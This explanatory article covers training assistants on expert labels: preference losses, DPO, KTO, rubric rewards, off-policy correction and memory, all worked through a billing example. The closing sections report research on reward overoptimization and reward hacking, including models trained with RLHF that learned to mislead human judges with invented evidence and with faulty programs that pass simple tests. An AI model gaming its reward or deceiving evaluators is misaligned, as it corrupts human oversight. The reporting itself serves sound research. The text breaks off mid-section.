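Here r is the reward model's score, y_w is the reply the person preferred, and y_l is the other reply. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.

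Suppose the reward model scores the specialist's explanation of the two charges at 1.2 and the assistant's apology at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the specialist prefers the explanation is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the specialist had preferred the apology, the loss would have been −log 0.31 = 1.17.

Training raises the score of the explanation and lowers that of the apology. The size of the gradient for each score equals the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, 0.31 here, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently have little effect. If one step moved both scores by 0.31, they would become 1.51 and 0.09, the probability of the right outcome would rise to 0.81, and the loss would fall to 0.22.

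Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would have given the same loss. The reward model can therefore add a different constant to its scores for each question without changing the loss, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves.

Both specialists failed 24 of the billing traces, so each of those traces gives two pairs with the same failed reply. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model overfitted when they shuffled related pairs into one dataset as if they were independent. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together, and the billing company should do the same.

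### What a corrected answer teaches by accident

A failed reply and its correction usually differ in more ways than the one that mattered. The specialist's version of the two-charges reply removes the promise of a refund. It may also be half as long, leave out the apology and use the billing department's vocabulary. The pair does not show which of these changes made the reply better.

Suppose every correction in the file is at least 40 words shorter than the reply it replaces. A reward model that scores only length, subtracting 0.1 points per word, would then give each correction at least a 98% chance of winning. It would rank all 80 pairs correctly without learning anything about billing, and a policy trained against it would learn to write very short replies. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, note that preference-based reward models tend to overfit length, formatting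 and annotators' biases. A reward model is especially likely to learn such features when a person wrote one text in each pair and a model wrote the other, because the person's text is always the preferred one. In ordinary RLHF both replies come from a model, and Misra and colleagues point out that this difference affects both the theory and the performance of preference training.

The company can check for the problem by testing how well length alone predicts the preferred reply, and can reduce it by asking the specialists to change only what is wrong. It can also have the assistant write several new replies to the same question and let a specialist choose among them. This takes more expert time, but the assistant then writes both replies in each pair.

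### Direct preference optimization

DPO trains the assistant on the same pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the last step of RLHF, which maximizes the reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model, π_ref. The policy that does this best has a known form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

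The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities of all replies to x add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible reply. But solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β × log Z(x)

and the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another for the same x, so the term with Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the probabilities of the two replies:

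loss = −log σ(β × log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β × log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the correction 148 times as likely as before (a logarithm of 5) and the failed reply a twentieth as likely (a logarithm of −3). The difference, scaled by β, is 0.1 × (5 − (−3)) = 0.8. This gives a probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37, as in the Bradley-Terry example.

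Logarithms of −2 and −10 would also give 0.8. The loss can therefore fall even when the specialist's correction becomes less likely than it was before training, as long as the failed reply's probability falls by a larger factor. A team using DPO should track both probabilities as well as the loss.

DPO works best when the reference model wrote the replies. In the billing company's pairs, another company's model wrote the original reply and a person wrote the correction. When the original model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first tune a model on the preferred answers and use that as the reference. For the billing company, this means supervised tuning on the corrections, followed by DPO.

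### Learning from unpaired passes and failures

KTO needs only replies with a good or bad mark, which suits the 144 traces that both specialists passed and for which no correction exists. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, in which the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky described how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The method measures how much more likely a reply has become during training, r = log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], and compares this with a reference point, z₀:

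loss for a good reply = λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

loss for a bad reply = λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good (desirable) and bad (undesirable) replies count, and β again controls how far the policy moves. The reference point is the average of r over the policy's own replies. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it with little computation by pairing questions with replies to other questions in the same batch. If r is 8 above the reference point and β is 0.1, the logistic function again gives 0.69. The loss is then 0.31 × λ_D for a good reply and 0.69 × λ_U for a bad one.

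If the policy raises the probability of good replies by drifting far from the reference model overall, the reference point z₀ rises too, and the loss hardly improves. The loss is also nearly flat when r is very high or very low, so replies with such values barely affect training. This limits the effect of some mislabeled examples, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it can also keep the model from learning difficult examples whose labels are correct.

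The recommended way to balance unequal numbers of good and bad replies is to choose their weights, λ_D and λ_U, so that the ratio of (λ_D × number of good replies) to (λ_U × number of bad replies) is between 1 and 1.5. With 320 passes, 80 failures and λ_D set to 1, λ_U should be between about 2.7 and 4. An even higher λ_U is suggested where avoiding harm matters most, as it might for false promises of refunds.

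### Verdicts on different questions

Pairing a pass from one trace with a failure from another would produce thousands of preference pairs from the billing file, but most of them would train a reward model on the wrong thing. Suppose a passing reply to "When is my payment due?" is paired with the failed reply about the two charges. A reward model can rank this pair correctly by scoring every question about due dates high and every question about double charges low. When the assistant later answers a customer, the question is already fixed, so such a reward model would not help it choose between an apology and an explanation.

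Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, separate the two kinds of information. Suppose people rate two replies to one question 4 and 2, and a reward model scores them 3 and 1. The gap between the replies is right but the average is one point too low. The squared error of a model that predicts ratings always splits into these parts:

total error = error in the differences between replies + (mean score − mean rating)²

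When a question has only one reply, the error in the differences between replies is zero by definition, and all of the error is in the question's average. The billing company's 200 traces have one reply each, so a pass/fail classifier trained on them can learn which replies are better only by generalizing across questions. Adding the 80 corrections as passing replies gives the classifier some direct comparisons, but the corrections also differ from the original replies in style and length.

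Information about averages is still valuable when a company chooses which old replies to reuse for tuning, because it needs scores that it can compare across questions. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical reward models with and without the second term, and used them to pick the best 30% of replies from a large pool. At the larger model size, the version without the term was slightly better at ranking replies to the same question (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%), but the replies it picked had ratings 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

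Sun and colleagues are more favorable to comparing replies to different questions. They argue that the Bradley-Terry model does not require a shared question, and that replies to different questions tend to differ more in quality, which makes it easier for people to pick the better one. Their argument assumes that someone compares the two replies, but a pass and a failure from separate traces do not record such a comparison. People may also find these comparisons awkward. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), workers compared each response with the one to the previous question, and favored the current response in 70% of their answers.

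The distinction also matters when a team trains the assistant directly. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared methods that raise the preferred reply's score relative to the other reply's, as DPO does, with methods that treat each reply separately. This choice affected quality more than the other design choices they examined, and they attribute the effect to prompt-specific biases. All their data was in pairs, so their result does not show that a company with unpaired verdicts should avoid KTO.

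### When the specialists disagree

The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise. Sun and colleagues explain that it assumes every reply has one true value, which each person sees with a random personal error. This is reasonable when a specialist misreads an account record, but wrong for refunds on day 31, where the two specialists follow different policies.

Suppose the assistant refuses a day-31 refund, and the company averages the two verdicts into a target of 0.5. The classifier then minimizes its loss by giving the reply a 50% chance of passing, as it would if the company had entered the two verdicts separately. If replies that approve such refunds also average 0.5, both kinds of reply get a score of zero, and the reward gives the assistant no incentive to change its behavior. The average also hides whether the specialists both consider a reply borderline or hold firm, opposite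 opinions about it.

Supervised tuning on both specialists' corrections instead trains the model to match the mix of answers in its training data. If half the corrections on such questions are refusals and half are approvals, the assistant will approve roughly half of the requests, and two customers in the same position could get opposite answers.

With KTO, the result depends on the weights. When λ_D and λ_U are equal, a pass and a failure for the same reply cancel exactly, so together they have no effect on the model. But the company has more passes than failures and would set λ_U to as much as 4 to balance them. That weight would also make each "fail" outweigh the "pass" on the same reply, so training would follow the stricter verdict and make the replies in all 32 disputed traces less likely.

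A third specialist would create a majority, but a model trained with DPO might still favor the minority's reply. Suppose two of the three prefer the refusal. With β at 0.1, the ideal DPO policy multiplies the reference model's odds in favor of the refusal by 2^10, or 1,024. If the approval was more than 1,024 times as likely as the refusal under the reference model, it stays more likely after training. Such a ratio is not unusual between two long texts, because small differences at each token multiply. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that KTO with equal weights instead raises the majority's reply relative to the minority's, and they acknowledge that siding with the majority is not always fair. The company should decide its policy on day-31 refunds before training.

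### Turning reasons into a rubric reward

The specialists' reasons can become criteria for grading replies that nobody has labeled. Gunjal and colleagues give each prompt its own rubric and compute the reward as a weighted share of the criteria that a reply meets:

r(x, y) = [w₁c₁(x, y) + … + w_k c_k(x, y)] / (w₁ + … + w_k)

Each c is 1 if a judge finds that the reply meets the criterion and 0 if not, w is the criterion's weight, and k is the number of criteria. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards between 0 and 1, so prompts with long rubrics do not produce larger rewards. With only one criterion, the reward is a single pass/fail check.

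The two-charges trace might have this rubric, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues use for essential criteria, pitfalls, important criteria and optional ones:

| Criterion | Weight | Assistant's apology | Specialist's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the second charge is the annual fee | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids promising a refund | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions the credit for the unused half of March | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
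| Is warm in tone | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | **0.3 / 2.9 = 0.10** | **2.6 / 2.9 = 0.90** |

The pitfall criterion is worded positively, so a reply earns the points by avoiding the mistake. Unlike a preference pair, the rubric gives tone an explicit weight of 0.3 and does not score length.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that a weighted sum can hide large differences between replies. A reply that meets only the first criterion and one that meets only the last two both score 1.0 / 2.9, or 0.34. Their alternative estimates quality from the whole pattern of verdicts, accounting for how hard each criterion is and how well it separates good replies from bad ones. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving a judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score.

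*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) explains that rubric scores can also provide training data for DPO. The current assistant writes both replies in a preference pair, and the rubric scores determine which one is preferred.

A team can also train on the reasons without turning them into numbers. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, object that "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both become a score of 0.8. Their model learns to produce a reply y from the question and the comment c that the reply received:

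loss = −log π(y | x, c)

After training, the team gives the model a favorable comment and asks for a reply that would deserve it. Because most of the replies in the training data are flawed, the method relies on the model's understanding of language to infer from the comments what a good reply looks like.

### Old labels and a new model

Suppose the company changes models, and the new assistant never promises refunds for upgrade charges but makes up the amount of the credit. The old replies contain no examples of this error, so a reward model fitted to them has to extrapolate, and it may give a high score to any reply that explains the annual fee.

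Training causes the same problem even if the company never switches models, because the policy's replies gradually become less like those the specialists labeled. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited labels on the old replies would not generally solve it. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and the approximation that fits the old replies best is usually not the best one for the new replies.

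They correct for the change by giving each stored pair a weight:

weight = [π_new(y_w | x) × π_new(y_l | x)] / [π_old(y_w | x) × π_old(y_l | x)]

If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to write the first reply and half as likely to write the second, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. Pairs that resemble the new policy's writing therefore have more influence on the reward model. But the weights can become extreme. If the new policy makes each token of a 200-token reply just 5% more likely, that reply alone multiplies the weight by about 17,000, and a few pairs dominate the training. Raising the weights to a power below 1 reduces this effect but adds some bias. A power of 0.1 would turn 17,000 into about 2.7.

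The billing company could not easily use this correction. It requires the old model's probability for each reply, which a vendor may not provide, and it assumes that the old model wrote both replies in the pair. Weighting also cannot add an error that is missing from the stored replies. The usual remedy, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is to collect new preference labels after some training.

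DPO and KTO don't need a separate reward model, but they still train on stored replies. If the company's small model would never have written the apology, training it to make that reply less likely does little to correct the mistakes it does make. Rubrics and corrected answers can still be used with any model.

### The record a reusable label needs

A company that may later train on its labels has to store more information than it needs to calculate a pass rate. Most of this extra information is easy to save when the labels are collected and difficult or impossible to reconstruct afterward.

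| What to store | Why training needs it |
|---|---|
| Full input and context, including the account record, retrieved documents and system instructions | It is the x in every formula. Without the account record, the assistant would learn to state charges that it cannot see. |
| Exact output and any corrected answer | They supply y and the preference pairs. |
| Model version and settings, with token probabilities if available | DPO needs a suitable reference model, and correcting for a changed policy needs the old probabilities. |
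| Labeler | The company can find disputes and separate strict graders from bad replies. |
| Version of the criteria | The company can relabel or leave out verdicts that follow an abandoned standard. |
| Reason for the verdict | Reasons become rubric criteria and show whether the fault lay in the model or in the search function. |

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, a model for predicting people's scores for single responses explained only about 5% of the variation. The researchers suspected that individual workers leaned toward high or low scores, and noted that workers rarely changed their score within a session. A team can adjust for such habits only if it knows who gave each score. Knowing which version of the criteria was used would similarly help with the missing apologies in the billing file, where ten passes were given before the specialist adopted the new standard.

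The full context also includes customers' personal details. Ouyang and colleagues removed identifying information from their training prompts so that the model would not learn it. The billing company can replace names and card numbers with placeholders, but it has to keep the dates, plans and amounts because they show why the second charge was correct.

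## Experiments that train models on expert labels and rubrics

In published experiments, small models trained on expert-checked rubrics or preferences usually score well above their untrained versions. It is harder to show that the experts caused the gain. When researchers replaced experts' rubrics with rubrics written by a strong language model, the trained models did nearly as well. But the language model's input often included something experts had supplied, such as a preferred answer.

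### Physicians' edits and model-written drafts

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured one part of the physicians' contribution separately. They collected 7,034 medical questions that people had asked chatbots, each with answers from two models. Three physicians independently chose the better answer to each question. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the questions, which means that two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average, and they matched the original users' choices 60 to 64% of the time. GPT-5.1 was then given the physicians' majority choice and drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question. One physician suggested corrections and another checked the revised rubric, for up to three rounds.

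The 111 physicians spent 632 hours on this work at $24 an hour, or $2.16 per question. If those hours include the three votes on each pair, a physician spent about a minute on each task, which is quick for comparing two medical answers or checking up to 20 criteria.

Lyu and colleagues then grouped recurring criteria and worked with physicians to condense them into 119 general principles, sorted by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. For example, an answer to a serious question that only a physical examination could settle should state its limits and avoid a definite diagnosis. GPT-5.1 can turn the relevant principles into a rubric for a question that no physician has seen.

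The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning, using a larger Qwen3 model to check its answers against the rubrics. The table gives the smaller model's scores out of 100 on HealthBench, on HealthBench's hard subset, and on the safety and ethics part of LLMEval-Med, another medical test.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench-Hard | HealthBench | Safety and ethics |
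|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Rubrics made from the principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| The same, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

On HealthBench-Hard, the model gained 16.0 points when trained with the unedited draft rubrics and 17.7 with the physician-revised ones. The edits made a larger difference on HealthBench as a whole, where the model gained 6.3 points with the drafts and 10.4 with the revised rubrics. However, the model trained with the drafts did better on safety and ethics. Differences of a point or two could easily change with another training run.

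The drafts also contained expert input, because GPT-5.1 based them on the physicians' votes. Lyu and colleagues did not train a model on rubrics drafted from the users' votes or without any votes, so their comparison shows the effect of the editing but not the effect of the physicians' votes.

Their best result came from a larger Qwen3 model, whose score on HealthBench-Hard rose from 15.0% to 33.4%. It trained on rubrics made from the principles, including rubrics for the 16,872 extra questions, so physicians had never seen most of its rubrics. It scored higher than OpenAI's o3 (31.6%), a 2025 model, and slightly lower than Baichuan-M2 (34.7%), a medical model of similar size.

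### Rubrics written from reference answers

Gunjal and colleagues more directly compared rubrics written by humans with rubrics written by models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | Score on held-out questions |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
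| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics led to a score 1.1 points lower than the rubrics OpenAI's o3-mini wrote with a reference answer. That gap means little, since what appears to be nearly the same setup scored 37.2% in another of the researchers' experiments. Reference answers clearly helped o3-mini, but a better rubric writer could partly make up for not having them. GPT-4o's rubrics, written without reference answers, led to a score of 34.2%, close to the result for the physicians' rubrics.

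Imitating expert answers gave the lowest score in the table. The test may have exaggerated this method's disadvantage, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the trained models, which favors models trained on its judgements. Even so, the results suggest that a language model could usefully turn each of the billing specialists' 80 corrected answers into a rubric, and the specialists would only have to check the criteria.

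*ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used physicians' corrections to improve how a model wrote rubrics. Gemini 3 Pro wrote rubrics for medical questions, physicians corrected a batch of 500, and the corrected rubrics became examples in the prompt for later batches. Eventually 96.4% of the rubrics passed expert review. The scoring rules also rank any answer with a safety violation below every answer without one. A billing company could treat false promises of refunds the same way, so that a warm tone could not make up for them.

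Geng and colleagues compared their rubrics with others by relabeling an existing set of medical preference pairs and tuning the same model on each version. The model scored 81.9 with their rubrics, 79.0 with rubrics made by Gunjal and colleagues' method, and 80.5 with the original labels. The two kinds of rubric differ in structure as well as in the physicians' corrections, so the comparison can't show how much the corrections contributed.

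In their abstract, Geng and colleagues attribute gains of 22.3% in accuracy and 21.7% in safety to the trained assistant. In their results, however, they give the same figures as the reward model's improvement over an untuned model at choosing between two answers, with overall accuracy rising from 64.3% to 86.6%. These figures are therefore poor evidence of how much the assistant's answers improved. The researchers separately report that the assistant beat versions trained with other reward signals on HealthBench and on their own test.

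### A stronger model as the teacher

A team might not need new expert labels if a stronger model can supply good answers. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on general requests in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They first trained two small models to imitate DeepSeek-V3's answers. Each small model judged pairs of answers, using DeepSeek-V3's answer as a reference, and was then trained on its own verdicts with DPO.

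The resulting models did about as well as models trained with ArmoRM, an existing reward model fitted to preference data. Adding references to the self-judging process raised scores by an average of 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard, two tests in which a language model grades answers to open-ended requests.

The instructions to the judge made a large difference. In a separate test of 11 judges, average accuracy was 73.7% with the researchers' best prompt without a reference, and 74.0 to 74.8% with a reference but little guidance on how to use it. Accuracy rose to 79.1% when the judges were told to check facts against the reference and penalize extra material.

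A stronger model can replace the experts only when it has their knowledge. Much medical knowledge is public, which may explain why model-written rubrics did so well in these studies. DeepSeek could probably write a good explanation of the two charges if it had the account record. It could not determine whether the company wants to approve refunds on day 31, because the company has not decided.

Contracts can also prevent a company from using a stronger model as a teacher. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use forbade customers from using its models' outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI's. Whether a small model that only answers billing questions would count as a competitor is a legal question. Providers revise these terms, so the company should read the current version before it trains on a hosted model's answers.

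### Preferences from a teaching staff

Experts may have more to add when they know local habits that a general model does not. Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech studied such a case in *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*. They ran their system in two offerings of a university probability course, one with 330 students and 15 teaching assistants and the other with 289 students and 13 assistants.

For each student's answer, the grading page showed an assistant two suggested comments, one from GPT-4o and one from a tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. The assistant could pick one, edit one or write a new comment. Picking a suggestion produced one preference pair, while editing one or writing a new comment produced two, because the resulting comment counted as better than both suggestions. After each assignment, the researchers trained the Llama model on the new pairs with DPO, using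 1,408 examples on average.

In a blind comparison, ten current and former members of the course staff preferred the tuned model's comments in 56.8% of cases and GPT-4o's in 40.2%, and found neither acceptable in the rest. They rated the tuned model's comments 3.13 out of 5 for insight, against 2.79 for GPT-4o's. A Llama model trained only to imitate comments from earlier terms scored 2.82, so training on the preference pairs seems to have made the comments more insightful than imitation alone did.

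This is the clearest evidence here that application feedback can make a small model more useful to the people who gave the feedback. However, the Llama model learned from GPT-4o as well as from the experts, because whenever an assistant picked GPT-4o's comment, it learned to prefer GPT-4o's text. The researchers also did not test whether including comments that the staff liked in GPT-4o's prompt would have let it match the Llama model.

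In everyday grading, the assistants still wrote between 49% and 71% of the comments themselves, excluding one assignment that had technical problems. In the first round they wrote 71.2%, so about five out of six preference pairs compared a human comment with a machine-written one. As with the billing corrections, the model may have learned differences in style as well as quality.

Even after training, the model suggested improvements less often than the teachers did. According to an automated grader, 32% of the teachers' comments suggested an improvement, as did 23% of GPT-4o's and 16% of the tuned model's. Woodrow and colleagues did not measure whether students learned more.

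### Small label sets and small test sets

A reward model can learn from a few hundred labels and then rate thousands more examples. In *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), six annotators scored 500 exam questions about cancer treatment from 1 to 5 on clinical criteria such as plausibility and accuracy. A reward model trained on those scores then rated another 15,500 questions. The researchers combined its ratings with language models' ratings of general quality, and kept 7,747 of the 16,000 questions for their benchmark. They did not train any model to raise the reward model's score.

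The paper calls the six annotators medical experts. One was a third-year medical student, and the others were students or researchers in fields such as epidemiology, genetics and stem cell biology, all aged 24 to 28. Each question received only one score per criterion, so the annotators' agreement is unknown.

The reward model's mean squared error on validation questions was 0.28, which means a typical error of about half a point. Whether that is good depends on how much the annotators' scores varied. If half of the scores had been 4 and half 5, always predicting 4.5 would have given a mean squared error of 0.25, which is lower. The study did not compare the reward model with an ordinary judge on the clinical criteria, so its results do not show that the 500 labels were necessary.

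Even a small gain from expert-written criteria is hard to establish with a small test set. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using a set of 402 prompts with detailed instructions. Experts had written an average of 7.44 criteria per prompt. The model trained on 80% of the prompts, and the other 81 were used for validation. Gemini 3 Flash checked responses against the criteria and supplied the reward. Judging cost about $12 for the whole run.

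The researchers saved ten versions of the model during training, tested each on the 81 validation prompts and reported the best one. Its average score was 0.795, compared with 0.756 before training. But they used the same prompts to choose the version and to score it, so its score is partly luck. The reported effect size implies that the standard error of the gain is about 0.017. If the ten versions were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would look about 0.026 better than it really was, which is two-thirds of the 0.039 gain. The actual bias is probably smaller, because versions saved close together make similar errors.

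Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge this weakness. They also had both versions of the model write new answers and used GPT-5.4-mini to grade them. The gain fell to 0.023, which could easily be due to chance. Because the answers and the judge both changed, the check can't show which of them made the gain smaller. They did not compare the experts' criteria with model-written ones, so the result would not show the value of expertise even if the gain were certain.

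### Keeping feedback in memory

A company can also give a model the experts' feedback as text, without changing its weights. MemAlign does this for judges, and *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) does it for agents that handle requests from simulated bank customers. In each of 97 tasks, the agent had to find the right rules in about 700 policy documents and make the correct changes to a database.

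After each conversation, the agent wrote a rule for future use, in the form "when this happens, do that". In one version of the experiment, the agent's only feedback was whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. It then tried all the tasks again, for four rounds in total. The table shows the average success rate over the four rounds.

| Feedback in memory | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
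|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Success or failure only | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Success or failure, with corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| Rules that the other model wrote from corrections | 28.9% | 31.4% |

Corrections were much more useful than verdicts alone. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without memory, it solved 22 at least once with corrections and five with verdicts only. An agent told only that it failed can avoid repeating an action, but it still has to find the right one. However, once the agent had solved a task, it solved it again in the next round 88% of the time with verdicts only and 65% of the time with corrections.

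The last row shows another advantage of storing feedback as text. If the billing company changes models, the new model can use the old one's rules, while a tuned model's weights are of little use to a different model. Mistral Large did better with Claude's rules than with its own, so a weaker model again benefited from a stronger one. Part of this gain came from starting with a full memory.

Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system. The feedback they used came from an evaluator and was always correct and consistent, unlike feedback from the billing specialists, who disagree about day-31 refunds.

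In two other experiments, giving models text in the prompt also worked better than training them, with some qualifications. When Li and colleagues put the relevant cancer guideline into the prompt, most models answered many more exam questions correctly. When they trained a smaller group of models on the same guidelines, most improved only marginally. However, the guideline contained the answer, so models with it in the prompt could take the answer from there.

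Rao and Callison-Burch used a language model to improve the instructions of an agent that reviews scientific papers. The model revised a vague one-line instruction after seeing which rubric criteria the reviews had failed. The average score rose from 0.47 to 0.85, compared with 0.82 for instructions prepared by experts. With a different judge and newly written reviews, the revised instructions scored 0.74 and the experts' scored 0.78. The revision was clearly better than the vague instruction, but the results don't show whether it was better or worse than the experts' version.

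### Gains beyond the labeled cases

The memory experiment gives little evidence that lessons from one task helped with another. The agents tried all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so by late in the first round the memory held lessons from dozens of other tasks. Yet with corrections, Mistral Large solved only nine tasks in that round, against six without memory, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26, against 22. Tablan and colleagues suggest that the tasks had little in common. Billing complaints recur more often, so the company might gain more from such a memory, though probably mostly on problems that closely resemble earlier ones.

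Training a model to imitate example answers has also failed to produce lasting improvement on new questions. Before training with rubrics, Lyu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write 9,000 example answers to 3,000 HealthBench questions, using the rubrics and physicians' ideal answers as guides. A small model trained to imitate these answers improved from 41.3% to about 52% on the training questions but made no lasting gains on 2,000 other questions.

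The rubric training did carry over. With computation held fixed, the model did better when it saw more questions fewer times each, and the largest improvement came between 1,000 and 5,000 questions. The billing company's 200 traces fall well below that range, although its assistant has a much narrower task.

Training on physician-revised medical rubrics also raised the small model's creative writing score on Arena-Hard from 13.2 to 55.3. Medical knowledge can't explain this gain. Lyu and colleagues think the model became better at following instructions and organizing its answers. It may also have learned a style that language-model judges score highly, since such judges supplied both the training rewards and the creative writing scores.

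A team can check for this kind of problem by testing the trained model in a different way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) did this while studying how to train Anthropic's older Claude models to behave well. Training a model on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not its behavior in separate audits. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents that explained how Claude should act and why also helped. The study was about an AI's conduct, so it is only indirect evidence about expert labels on billing answers, but it shows that a model can score higher on familiar cases without improving elsewhere.

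The billing company could check for this by holding back an entire type of problem from training. For example, it could leave out all traces about plan upgrades, then ask the specialists to grade the assistant's answers to new upgrade questions. If those answers were no better than before, the training would have improved only the kinds of answers the specialists had already labeled.

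## Experiments on optimizing hard against expert-based rewards

As training moves an assistant's replies away from those the experts labeled, a high reward becomes weaker evidence of quality. In many experiments since 2022, quality rose with the reward at first, then stalled or fell. Researchers call this fall overoptimization. They call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without improving its answers, or while making them worse. The early experiments used reward models trained on preferences, while work from 2026 mostly uses rubric rewards.

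### Reward model overoptimization

Tracking quality throughout training requires many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. Their "gold" standard was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model and recorded both scores. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

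Besides reinforcement learning, they tried best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. They measured how far the optimized model had moved from the original by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and called its square root d. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

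R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Here α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β determines how soon the gain turns into a loss. Both depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. At d = 3, or the best of about 22,000 answers, it falls to 0.75, even though the small reward model scores the chosen answer higher than at d = 2. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces d inside the brackets, so the score falls more slowly with distance.

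More data and larger reward models gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, the reward models did little better than chance, and the billing company has only 80 preference pairs. Reward models built on today's language models may need fewer comparisons, but one trained on 80 pairs would still need careful testing. A penalty for drifting from the original model did not help much. At any given distance from that model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early.

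Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The company also can't calculate in advance how far it can optimize with 80 pairs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

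### Wrong answers that people approve

In a real project the gold standard is a person, and training can also make that person's verdicts less accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems, both tasks with known answers. They scored the answers to the questions with reward models fitted to human judgements. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests. They then paid 45 people to judge answers from before and after training.

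Approval rose by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points on the questions and by 14.3 on the programs, but accuracy barely improved. People also became worse at catching errors. Among answers that were wrong both before and after training, the share people accepted rose by as much as 24.1 points on the questions and by 18.3 on the programs. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the tests people tried.

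The evaluators had only three minutes for a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens and ten minutes for a program. Experts with more time would surely have caught more errors, and the models are old and small. But expert labels are usually quick judgements too. If the billing specialists approve a reply without opening the account record, a reward fitted to their verdicts will favor replies that look right to someone who hasn't checked it.

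### Grader error

A rubric reward can go wrong because the grader credits a criterion that the answer does not meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

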